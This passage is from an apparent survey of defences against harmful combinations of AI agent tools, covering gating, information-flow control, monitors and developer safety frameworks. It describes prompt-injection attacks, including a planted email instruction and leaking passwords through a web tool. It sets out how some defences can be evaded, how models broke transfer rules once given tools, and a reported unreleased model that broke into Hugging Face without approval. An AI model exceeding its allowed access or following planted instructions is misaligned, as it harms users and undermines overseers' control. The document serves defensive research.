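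Blocking every tool set that matches the data-exfiltration pattern would bar most ordinary assistants. An assistant that summarises a document and looks up a fact online must both read files and connect out, which is enough to match. In the ClawHub collection, 70.5% of skills connect out and 45.6% read files, so about 95% of random sets of five skills would have both capabilities. The checker only warns about the pattern, but people soon learn to ignore a warning that nearly every agent triggers, especially when the human audit upheld just 2 of 20 such matches.

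Some critical patterns are just as common in ordinary software. The "credential theft" pattern matches skills that use credentials and make outbound connections, which an email skill does whenever it logs in. The checker would block that skill even if it were the only one installed. Because the checker reports only new matches, a user who accepts the data-exfiltration warning once will not see it again when a later skill reads more sensitive files.

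The checker also catches only its ten patterns. None of them combines reading files with writing them, so it would pass a skill that picks out old files and another that deletes files, although together they could destroy an archive. Wang and colleagues describe the checker as complete only for the ten patterns, and only if the capability labels are correct. They suggest that a small language model could catch more by reading the skills' instructions, but the check would then not always give the same answer.

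### Combining the tools' policies

*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, from Microsoft, attaches a policy to each tool instead of listing bad combinations. Each policy states, among other things, the most sensitive data the tool handles (public, internal, confidential or restricted), whether it sends data outside, which networks it may run in, and how long a session with it may last. Before a session starts, software combines the policies of all the requested tools by taking the strictest value for each item. It refuses the session if the combined policy is contradictory, for example if one tool handles confidential data and another sends data outside.

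This check can also find conflicts that don't show up when tools are compared two at a time. Suppose one tool may run in networks A and B, another in B and C, and a third in A and C. Any two of these tools have a network in common, but no network allows all three.

The Microsoft researchers applied the method to 32 tools governed by 16 policies. In the default mode, every tool must have clearance for the most sensitive data in the session. The looser mode drops that requirement but still keeps sensitive data away from tools that send data out.

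| Mode | Pairs of policies blocked | Groups of three blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 79.2% (95 of 120) | 95.5% (535 of 560) |
| Looser | 42.5% (51 of 120) | 60.5% (339 of 560) |

These rates depend on how the catalogue rates its tools, as the paper acknowledges. The blocked combinations show more clearly how the restriction would limit an agent. Twenty-two of the tools mirror those of a real coding agent. In both modes, that agent could not have web search in the same session as its file reader, or even its to-do list, which the catalogue rates as internal. The paper suggests splitting long jobs into smaller sessions, but someone must then carry results between them, and an uncontrolled transfer would recreate the blocked combination.

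A further check, made during the session, records the most sensitive data the agent has touched and ends the session if the agent then tries to send anything out. In principle, this could allow looser admission rules, because an agent cleared for confidential files may open only public ones. The paper illustrates the check with three sessions, but each combines a tool rated for non-public data with one that sends data outside, so the paper's own admission rules would have blocked all three before this check could run.

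### Showing the agent fewer tools

An operator can also leave tools installed but hide most of them from the agent. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) proposes risk-aware causal gating, which shows the agent only the tools its task needs next. Each tool has a contract that lists the facts it requires, the facts it produces and its risk level. A risky tool's contract also lists authorisation facts, such as "recipient confirmed". The user's request becomes a set of facts that must hold at the end, such as "email sent".

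At each step, the software looks for the cheapest chain of tools $\pi$ from the current facts to the goal, where the cost is

$$\text{score}(\pi) = \sum_{t \in \pi} \big(1 + \lambda\, \text{risk}(t)\big)$$

and the risk is 0, 1 or 4 for low-, medium- and high-risk tools. With the default $\lambda = 2$, one high-risk tool costs as much as nine low-risk ones. The agent sees only the next tools on the chain, and sees a risky tool only once its authorisation facts hold. If they do not, the software shows a tool that can establish them. If no such tool exists, it shows no risky tool and asks for outside help.

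For example, an agent asked to summarise Dana's email about the budget gets tools for searching, reading and summarising, but not send_email. If the email contains a planted instruction to forward it to a stranger, the agent has no tool for doing so.

Iyer and Suresh Babu tested the rule with 100 simulated tools and 182 tasks. Of these tasks, 80 offered a risky tool that was tempting but unnecessary or unauthorised. The simulated agent obeyed any planted instruction if it could see the tool the instruction required.

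| Tools the agent sees | Risky tools visible per step | Planted instructions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 26 | 100% |
| The ten that best match the request's keywords | 2.66 | 100% |
| All that could run at that moment | 1.51 | 75% |
| Next on the shortest chain, ignoring risk | 0.20 | 25% |
| Risk-aware gating | 0.18 | 0% |

The agent completed every task under all five rules, so the gating did not reduce its usefulness here. With a smaller penalty of $\lambda = 0.5$, success fell to 89% because the software kept selecting short routes through risky tools and then withholding them.

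For each of seven hosted language models, 25% of planted instructions succeeded under the rule that ignores risk and none succeeded under risk-aware gating. This agreement is less impressive than it looks because the 25% is the share of stress tasks (20 of 80) in which the researchers had built a risky shortcut. The test also forced models to call a tool where the service allowed this, and the filter left them few tools to choose from, so the models' own tendencies hardly affected the result.

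The protection depends on where the authorisation facts come from. When the researchers let planted text set those facts, the success rate returned to 25%. The benchmark's arrangement also looks risky, because reading an email can establish that its recipient is confirmed, and reading a file can establish approval to delete it. The facts are supposed to come from verified data, not the message's text, but an operator who copied this design could give an agent the send tool just after it had read a hostile email. The gate doesn't check a visible tool's inputs, so the planted text could then change the address.

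Hiding tools at some steps also does not stop an agent from combining them. If a task needs both load_settings and send_to_web, the agent can read the passwords at step two and send them at step five, because the text is still in its context. Its reach during a task therefore includes everything it could do by combining all the tools the gate would show along the way, not just those visible at one moment. Iyer and Suresh Babu acknowledge that rating each tool's risk separately misses danger that comes from a sequence of tools. The method also depends on translating each request into facts. The benchmark supplied these translations, but if a model produced them in practice, a misreading could put a dangerous tool on the chain.

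### Following the data from tool to tool

ChainCaps, the system from Jiang and colleagues, restricts data instead of tools. Every value, such as a file's contents or a search result, has a budget, which is the set of destinations it may still reach. When a tool $t$ turns the values $x_1, \ldots, x_k$ into a new value $y$, the budget of $y$ is

$$B(y) = \text{Pass}(t) \cap B(x_1) \cap \cdots \cap B(x_k),$$

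where $\text{Pass}(t)$ is a limit that the tool's description sets on its output. A proxy, a program between the agent and its MCP servers, keeps track of the budgets. It refuses a call if the destination is missing from the budget of any value that contributed to the call.

Suppose an agent must use a summarising tool to prepare a report from a confidential salary file and public pay statistics. For simplicity, assume the tool adds no limits of its own.

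| Step | Resulting value | Permitted destinations |
|---|---|---|
| Read the salary file | salaries | user's screen, internal folder |
| Fetch the public statistics | statistics | user's screen, internal folder, outside email |
| Summarise both | summary | user's screen, internal folder |
| Email the summary outside | none | the proxy refuses the call |

The proxy catches the leak even if the summary quotes nothing from the salary file, because the budget depends on where the summary came from. An intersection can only remove destinations, so no chain of permitted steps can send data to a destination that was off limits for any of its sources. To make an exception, the operator can use a signed token that permits one particular call, once.

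After the model has read the salaries, no software can reliably tell whether its next sentence depends on them. ChainCaps therefore applies the strictest budget in the model's context to everything the model writes. An agent that has read the salary file can no longer email a supplier about an unrelated delivery. ChainCaps wrongly blocked 45% of a set of difficult but harmless cases. Resetting the context's budget at the start of each new task lowered this to 20%. But a reset is safe only if it also clears the text the agent has read, since otherwise the salaries remain in the context without their restrictions.

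Jiang and colleagues ran 56 attack tasks and 26 harmless ones three times each on five models.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without ChainCaps | With ChainCaps | Harmless tasks completed with ChainCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0% | 96% |

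The models differed widely without ChainCaps and very little with it, which is consistent with the proxy, rather than the model, providing most of the protection. Many of the remaining successful attacks used scripts or command-line tools, which can read a file and send it somewhere within one call. The proxy cannot detect data moving inside that call, so the code-execution objection applies here too.

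All of this assumes that the tools' descriptions are correct. In a separate test with descriptions written by experts, ChainCaps blocked every attack and let every harmless task finish. It blocked 90.9% of attacks when the descriptions were written from a checklist. With naive descriptions, it blocked only 27.3%, and half of the harmless tasks failed. The attack figures match 10 and 3 out of 11, so the test may have been small. A dishonest server operator could also write a false description on purpose.

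### Rules about information flow

ChainCaps is a form of information-flow control, an approach from the 1970s that labels data and restricts where the labelled data may go. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, describes how recent agent defences also use information-flow control to stop untrusted text from influencing important actions. A simple scale from public to secret can be too coarse, because a file may be allowed to appear in one program and be saved in one folder but not be emailed. ChainCaps records the permitted destinations themselves, so it doesn't need a separate label for every combination.

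*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows how an operator could derive such rules from an agent's job. Its example is a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. A user books an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease at a time that clashes with a meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting and, without any interference from an attacker, reveals the appointment in its email to the colleague.

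The operator starts by asking who could be harmed and how, then writes rules that software can enforce. One rule for this agent treats an event's details as private from anyone not attending, and forbids any email containing data that should be kept private from its recipient. Another requires the agent to send every attendee one email after each change. Limiting the tool set cannot enforce the second rule, because the harm comes from failing to act. In the proposed design, software outside the agent can block a flow, require it, allow it without asking, or ask the user to confirm it.

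To support such rules, Doshi and colleagues want every MCP tool to carry labels for its capabilities, the confidentiality of its data and how far its output can be trusted. They tested the idea in Alloy, a program that searches every possible run of a formal model up to a fixed size. Alloy found leaks without the rules and none with them. This shows the rules work in a small model where every label is correct. The researchers had not yet built software to enforce the rules on a real agent.

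In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a working system for agents that use a web browser. Website operators label each part of a page as trusted or untrusted and state who may read it. The software replaces untrusted or private text with a placeholder, so the agent can, for example, refer to a customer review without reading it. The agent can ask to see the text, but once it has read untrusted text, it needs the user's approval for any action that might use the user's account.

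The test used 28 linked websites, 56 harmless tasks, 56 attacks and five models. Whenever a model read untrusted text, the researchers let the attacker dictate its output. No attack succeeded against SPIDES, while 53.2% to 73.2% succeeded against SOPGuard, a defence that checks only data moving from one website to another. With SPIDES, the agents completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the harmless tasks, depending on the model.

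Zverev and colleagues say that these guarantees hold whichever model drives the agent, which is true, but only for attacks through untrusted text. If the agent has read only trusted text, the rules let it send private data to any website, on the assumption that no attacker could have prompted it. The rules would therefore allow the calendar leak, in which the agent copies the user's own appointment into an email without any outside influence. ChainCaps would stop the leak, as long as the appointment's budget did not include email to colleagues.

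### Labels that only tighten

Restrictions that can only grow stricter eventually get in the way of harmless work, a problem called label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues measured it in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), using a simulation without language models. They divided tasks of up to 20 tool calls among several agents, marked some calls as bringing in sensitive data, and calculated the share of calls that either brought in sensitive data or were made by an agent that had already received some. They treated this share as the loss of usefulness because a strict policy might block those calls.

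Layouts with direct links between cooperating agents did better than layouts without them, and the gap grew as tasks needed more calls. Using more agents reduced the overall loss, because each agent's context held less of the sensitive data. But if every agent can talk to every other, the number of links to monitor rises from 10 with five agents to 190 with twenty. Routing messages through a coordinator reduces the number of links but spreads the labels. When four of 20 calls were sensitive, the loss was about 5 percentage points higher with a central coordinator than with direct links. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents helped in every layout. For example, an operator could keep all the banking tools with one agent.

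No layout removed the loss entirely, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that operators also need a safe way to lift labels. Any such method could also let data escape by mistake. SPIDES relies on the user, who had to approve an average of 1.84 actions per completed task, which would mean about 92 requests a day at fifty tasks a day. The test assumed that the user always recognised an unsafe request, which is hard to believe given the evidence on approval fatigue.

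*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) gives part of this decision to a model. Its system allows messages to destinations on a trusted list and blocks messages to destinations on an untrusted list. For messages to anyone else, a separate model compares the text with the private records the agent has read. In one example, it compares a man's diagnosis with a proposed message about support groups. This interrupts the user less, but the model must now judge whether a hint about the diagnosis counts as a leak.

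### Checking combinations as they become active

None of these methods helps much if the dangerous change is to the agent's memory or instructions. The monitor from Zhang, Liu and colleagues covers those as well as tools. It examines combinations of two or three items, each from a different component (memory, prompts and skills, or tools).

The number of combinations grows quickly. If the other two components contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ items, a new item creates

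$$(1+n_1)(1+n_2)-1$$

new combinations. With 20 memory entries and 20 prompts and skills, one new tool creates 440. With 100 of each, it creates 10,200. The true number is larger still, because the formula leaves out combinations of two tools.

To avoid examining them all, the monitor keeps a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join any number of items. Each link represents a group of items that might interact. When the agent gains an item, the monitor finds related items already in the network and looks only at links within three steps of them. It uses those links as patterns to propose new groups, and a small language model, Qwen3-8B, discards the implausible ones. The rest of the network does not change.

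While the agent works, the monitor marks each item as active when it comes into use. Once every item in a group is active, a safety checker examines the agent's next action before it takes effect. For example, the two updates that together give Bob access to a bank account would form a group in the network, but the check would run only when a request made both active.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried the monitor on the pairs of updates from their earlier measurements and compared it with checking every action.

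| Benchmark | Failures with no monitor | With the monitor | Checking every action | Share of actions the monitor checked | Seconds added per task, monitor / every action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 22 of 157 | 2 | 1 | 33.6% | 32.5 / 103.9 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 | 0 | 0 | 20.1% | 28.1 / 139.5 |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 | 1 | 0 | 24.6% | 19.8 / 80.5 |

The highest remaining failure rate was 1.27%, on AgentDojo. Agents completed about as many tasks with the monitor as with a check on every action. Two existing methods, which test updates before the agent adopts them, left more failures (six and eight on AgentDojo), probably because the two dangerous items may never be used together in a test run.

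An operator would probably get worse results, because the safety checker applied the same criteria that the benchmark used to decide whether a run had failed, and operators have no such criteria for real work. The table also covers only pairs. The researchers did not report how many of the failures that need three updates the monitor stopped, although those failures are the main reason for using a hypergraph. The monitor is also certain to detect a group only if that group is in its network. If Qwen3-8B discards a dangerous group as implausible, no check takes place.

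### Caps, expiry dates and removal

A simpler limit is a cap on the number of tools, which software can enforce by counting. A cap of ten limits an agent to 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, but it doesn't prevent forbidden outcomes that need ten tools or fewer, such as the password leak, which needs two. Iyer and Suresh Babu tested a similar limit, the rule that showed the agent only the ten tools that best matched the request. It hid about nine tenths of the risky tools, but every planted instruction still succeeded. It also hid the tool the agent needed next at 18% of steps.

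Expiry dates limit how long tools are available together. In Microsoft's system, a session lasts only as long as its most restricted tool allows, from 2 hours for an isolated laboratory to 48 hours for a wiki reader. Installed tools could expire in a similar way, over longer periods. If an agent needs each of two tools on only three days in thirty, and the days are unrelated, both would be available together about 1% of the time instead of always. That could greatly reduce expected harm from accidents, but it would not limit reach, because a leak takes seconds and an attacker can wait for a day when both tools are available. The operator would also have to clear the agent's notes, or a password it saved on Monday could leak through a tool it receives on Thursday.

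Operators can remove unused tools with little downside, and the study of Claude Code repositories suggests that many could be removed, since nearly one in four installed skills duplicated another. But removing a duplicate leaves the agent's reach unchanged, because the other skill can still do the job. Reach shrinks only when the agent loses its last tool with a given capability. An operator who wants to reduce risk should therefore look for capabilities the agent no longer needs, starting with outgoing connections, and remove every tool that provides them.

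### What depends on a model's judgement

A restriction holds regardless of the agent's disposition if it would still work against a model trying to get around it. Most of these mechanisms would work against such a model for some actions but not others.

| Mechanism | Does it hold if the agent tries to cause harm? | What must be right |
|---|---|---|
| SkillReact's checker | Yes, for the patterns it blocks | capability labels, list of patterns |
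| Combined policies | Yes, for the flows they forbid | tool policies, labels on data |
| Risk-aware gating | Yes for hidden tools, no for visible ones | tool contracts, statement of the goal, source of authorisation |
| ChainCaps | Yes, for data movements the proxy can see | tool descriptions, initial budgets |
| SPIDES | Yes after the agent reads untrusted text, no before | website labels, user's approvals |
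| Hypergraph monitor | Only if other models judge correctly | filter model, safety checker |
| Caps and expiry | Yes, but they limit only number and time | enforcement outside the agent |

The hypergraph monitor uses separate software to decide when to check, so it does not rely on the agent's good intentions, but the other models whose judgement it relies on can make mistakes. When SkillReact's checker only warns, it also leaves a decision to a person.

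The fixed mechanisms can also depend on a model's judgement if a model writes the rules they enforce. Every tool needs a policy, contract or description, and with more than 177,000 public tools, operators will want models to write them. Jiang and colleagues list automatic generation of tool descriptions among their next steps. A proxy would then enforce a model's mistake as strictly as an expert's rule, and the mistake would affect every later call to that tool. An operator can limit this risk by having people write the descriptions for the few tools that hold secrets or send data out, and by blocking restricted data from any tool without a description.

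## Capability thresholds and re-testing when the tools change

Before releasing a model, its developer tests whether it could help with extreme harms, such as building a biological weapon or attacking critical computer systems. These tests use the tools available to the developer at the time. An operator may later connect the same model to a hundred others. If $c(M,T)$ is the dangerous capability of model $M$ with tools $T$, and $\tau$ is the threshold for concern, a test can at best show that

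$$c(M,T) < \tau.$$

A test of model $M$ with tools $T$ sets no upper limit on $c(M,T')$, the model's capability with a larger set of tools $T'$. More tools let the agent do more, and the model may also behave differently once it can carry out actions instead of only describing them.

### The same requests with and without tools

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested whether models that follow a rule in conversation still follow it when they have tools. The study gave two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, 250 requests to transfer money in a simulated bank. The rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger payment to get around the cap. Some requests were plain, while others used ambiguous wording, required arithmetic, claimed special authority or described an emergency.

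Each model handled every request under three conditions, for 1,500 runs in total. In the first, it had no tools and could only reply in text. In the second, it had a transfer tool, and the software recorded forbidden transfers but let them through. In the third, the software blocked them. This let the researchers score three kinds of risk: speech risk (advice that breaks the rules), attempt risk (a forbidden call that the software blocks) and effect risk (a forbidden transfer that goes through). The table combines attempts and effects.

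| Type of request | Llama 3.1 with tools | Mistral 7B with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 0% |
| Ambiguous wording | 85% | 76% |
| Arithmetic | 82% | 57% |
| Claimed authority | 44% | 26% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% |

In text, Llama never broke the rules. The paper's abstract reports the same for Mistral, but Mistral broke them in 18% of arithmetic requests, 18% of emergencies and 2% of requests that claimed authority.

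The headline rise from 0% to 85% overstates what the experiment shows, because a model with no transfer tool cannot make a forbidden transfer and so must score 0%. It is more informative that Llama never recommended breaking the rules but broke them in 63% of plain requests. A stronger control would have asked the model without tools to write out the call it would make. Tools also did not always increase violations. Mistral followed the rules in every plain request, and its violation rate in emergencies was 18% with or without tools.

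Yu and colleagues also conclude that blocking can hide many unsafe attempts, because Llama's attempt rate on arithmetic requests was 82% and its effect rate only 41%. But blocking cannot explain the gap, because the effect rate comes from runs in which the software blocked nothing. The way the runs were counted might explain it. If Llama broke the rules in 41 of 50 runs under each condition, its combined attempt rate would be 82 out of 100, and dividing the 41 completed transfers by all 100 runs would give 41%.

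The study covers one task in one simulated bank, with two models far less capable than the current best, so its rates are a poor guide to other agents. Recording attempts separately from completed transfers is still useful. If an agent keeps trying to make forbidden transfers and the software keeps stopping it, the operator knows that a new tool without the same block would probably lead to real losses.

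### Gains without retraining

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques that improve a model after training, including tools, better prompts and scaffolding (software that organises a model's work into steps). To compare improvements measured on different benchmarks, it expresses each one as a compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute $C$ performs as well with a new tool as a model trained with compute $C'$ performs without it, the gain is $C'/C$.

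| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Running cost, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (calculator, search engine and other tools) | over 20 on facts, maths and dates | about 0.1% | 1 |
| WebGPT (web browser) | over 13 on answering questions | about 0.01% | 1 |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 |
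| LATS (an agent that searches over possible solutions) | over 10 on coding | none | about 80 |

Toolformer, with 6.7 billion parameters, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on some benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and they say they have limited confidence in any single estimate. Most of their estimates are lower bounds, and each applies only to certain tasks, since a calculator helps with sums but not with translation. They also did not establish how far the gains add up when a model has several enhancements.

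Later measurements support the same conclusion, though they don't convert into training compute or measure progress towards a catastrophic capability. Tang and colleagues tested a scientific agent that became much more accurate as it learned to use its tools. Zhang, Shen and colleagues tested skills that made agents more accurate but less safe. Neither study changed the model, so both show that a test of the bare model can miss a large part of what an agent can do.

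Davidson and colleagues suggested that developers leave a safety buffer for later gains by applying protections before a model reached the dangerous level. Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, included a sixfold buffer for further scaling. Most of the enhancements in the review were worth more than a fivefold increase in compute, so one good tool could have used up nearly all of that buffer on the tasks it helped with, and Toolformer would have exceeded it.

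In its account of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) says its evaluations in one area were not designed to establish the buffer, because its techniques could not confidently predict the size of the buffer they provided. In October 2024, the company replaced the numerical buffer with a requirement to estimate informally how future research would affect results.

### What the safety frameworks require

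The main developers' frameworks and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all cover changes made after a test, but they rarely list a change in tools explicitly as a reason to re-test.

| Framework | Do new tools trigger a new evaluation? | Margin for later gains | Tools that a customer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No explicit trigger, but a report every 3 to 6 months | No fixed margin | No specific rule |
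| OpenAI, April 2025 | Yes, if a new agent or feature could plausibly cross a threshold | No fixed margin, but treats test results as a lower bound | No specific rule |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Only through a meaningful gain in the model's capabilities | Alert levels below the dangerous level | No specific rule |
| EU code, 2025 | Yes, if they materially undermine the case that risk is acceptable | An appropriate margin, with no number | The model's provider must respond if it has grounds for concern |

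Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires regular Risk Reports on all the company's publicly deployed models, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. An older version called for a full assessment after six months of accumulated improvements to a finished model, even without further training. The current version has no such requirement, though the regular reports could cover the same improvements.

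One of Anthropic's thresholds depends on access. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have "extensive access to sensitive assets" and moderate capacity for autonomy and subterfuge. A model could therefore cross this threshold because a company connected it to more systems, even if the model stayed the same.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closer to explicitly requiring re-testing when tools change. It covers agents that substantially extend what AI can do, and significant new features that make an earlier assessment out of date. A committee of OpenAI leaders decides unclear cases. The company tests models with the best scaffolding available, but treats the result as a minimum because people will find better ways to use the models. This principle is sensible, but it leaves open how far below a threshold a model must score.

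OpenAI has sometimes acted before it was sure. In August 2026, it strengthened safeguards for its model Astra because the model might have reached Critical, OpenAI's highest danger level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on September 1. The framework itself is also changing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company decided in August that the framework no longer suited the systems it was building.

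Google DeepMind's framework sets alert levels that should warn the company before a model reaches a dangerous capability between tests. Under the first version, from 2024, the company aimed to re-evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Tools that a customer adds would not trigger a new evaluation under either rule.

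The EU code is the most explicit, listing access to additional tools among the changes that can require a provider to update its report on a model's risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which summarises how the company complies, mentions further training and "integrations into OpenAI's systems" but not customers' tools. OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the report for its most capable models, and need not do so if their capabilities have not materially changed.

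### When a customer adds the tools

A customer who connects a model to new tools rarely takes over the developer's duty to test it. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. Connecting the model to a payment service or a laboratory robot uses no training compute. The customer may have other legal duties, for example if it uses AI in hiring or medicine, but the developer is still responsible for assessing the model's most serious risks.

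The developer, however, may never learn about a customer's private tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release. These reviews consider the model's access as well as its capabilities, but the customer adds a new tool after the last review. The customer knows about the tool but usually cannot run the developer's tests, such as those for biological weapons. Some of those tests also require a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests, which few customers should have.

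When a model runs on the developer's own servers, monitoring can cover part of this gap, because the developer can see the model's tool calls even if it knows nothing else about the tools. Constantin reports that OpenAI has monitored all of Astra's tool use since August 7, which adds roughly 20% to the computing cost. The system is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes, which may be soon enough to interrupt a long attack but not to stop a single harmful payment. This monitoring also doesn't help with open-weight models, which customers can run themselves.

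### Approving a range of changes in advance

Regulators of medical software have faced a similar problem, because manufacturers want to improve a product after it is approved. Normally, a manufacturer in the United States needs a new review for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a 2022 law, it can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without seeking approval each time.

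In its guidance for software that uses AI, the FDA asks for a plan that describes the intended changes, gives a protocol for testing and introducing them, and assesses their effects. For a program that detects strokes on brain scans, the plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from new scanners, as long as its accuracy on a fixed set of cases does not fall. Teaching the program to detect tumours would change its intended use, so the manufacturer would need a new review.

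An operator could write a similar plan for an agent. The operator might approve in advance any tool that only reads public data and runs without access to the company's network, but require a full review of any tool that uses credentials. Reviewers could then spend their time on the tools most likely to extend the agent's reach.

Two details of the FDA's approach would be especially useful. The manufacturer must compare the modified product with the original version, which helps prevent bio-creep, the build-up of small losses. It must also consider how the changes affect each other and their combined effect. For an agent, that would mean checking the whole set of installed tools, including those approved in advance under the plan.

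The analogy is weaker for agents with open-ended purposes. A stroke detector has one job, and developers can check that it still does it well by testing it on scans with known diagnoses. For an agent, the protocol would have to test for forbidden outcomes as well as performance. The plan would also have to lapse whenever the underlying model changed, because the earlier tests might no longer apply. The FDA can hold one manufacturer responsible for a product and its changes, but an agent's model, tools and configuration may come from three different companies.

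### From stolen passwords to catastrophe

The experiments on combinations of tools mostly measured stolen data and unsafe commands in test environments. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* addresses much larger harms, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even the lower threshold in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, set with legal requirements in mind, is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The 17% rate of harm with complementary skills is not evidence of how often agents would cause harm on that scale.

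Combining capabilities could also enable a catastrophe, since an agent could acquire the ones it needs through approvals that are each reasonable on their own. But it would then have to complete a long series of difficult steps without anyone noticing and stopping it. Leaking a password may take two tool calls, while a biological attack would require materials, equipment and laboratory work that most agents cannot access.

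There is still a serious case that accumulated tools could carry an agent past a dangerous threshold. OpenAI's Critical level for biology includes a model that "can be connected to tools and equipment" to make a biological threat without human intervention. Without the equipment, the model could only give instructions. Davidson and colleagues cited researchers who had already connected a language model to robotic hardware for making chemicals, and pointed out that such additions are cheap, so many more people can make them than can train a frontier model.

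One argument that the model matters more than its tools is that success on long tasks depends heavily on skill. Suppose an attack takes 50 steps, the agent has every tool it needs, and the steps succeed or fail independently. An agent that completes each step 90% of the time would finish the attack about 0.5% of the time, while one that completes each step 99% of the time would finish it about 61% of the time. A better model can therefore make an impractical attack feasible without any new tools. It can also write tools that a weaker model would have to be given.

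Recent ratings fit this view. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) rated the company's best released model High for cybersecurity, one level below Critical. Less than two months later, Astra reached Critical. Both ratings used the same framework, which calls for testing with the best available scaffolding, so the model was probably the main difference. However, the scaffolding may have improved too, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

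An incident during testing also shows that a list of tools can understate a capable model's reach. Constantin reports that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had approved Hugging Face's systems as a tool. OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time because it had underestimated what the model could do.

The two cases conflict less than they seem to, partly because OpenAI's definition of its Critical threshold already assumes tools. Astra's Critical rating means that it can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". If the developer tested with tools as good as any that customers will later add, new tools cannot push the model over the threshold, but they can give a particular agent the access it needs to do the damage. If the developer's tools were worse, the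 rating may be too low, and later additions will reveal abilities that the tests missed.

For catastrophic harm, the evidence favours checking the model's ability first and its access second. Fifty document-reading tools are unlikely to make a weak model dangerous on this scale, but one unrestricted network connection might be enough to make a model like Astra dangerous. An operator should therefore repeat its review when it changes the model, even if the tools stay the same, and ask the developer which tools the safety tests included. If those tests did not cover anything like a proposed connection to laboratory equipment or industrial controls, the model's rating is not a good reason to approve the connection.
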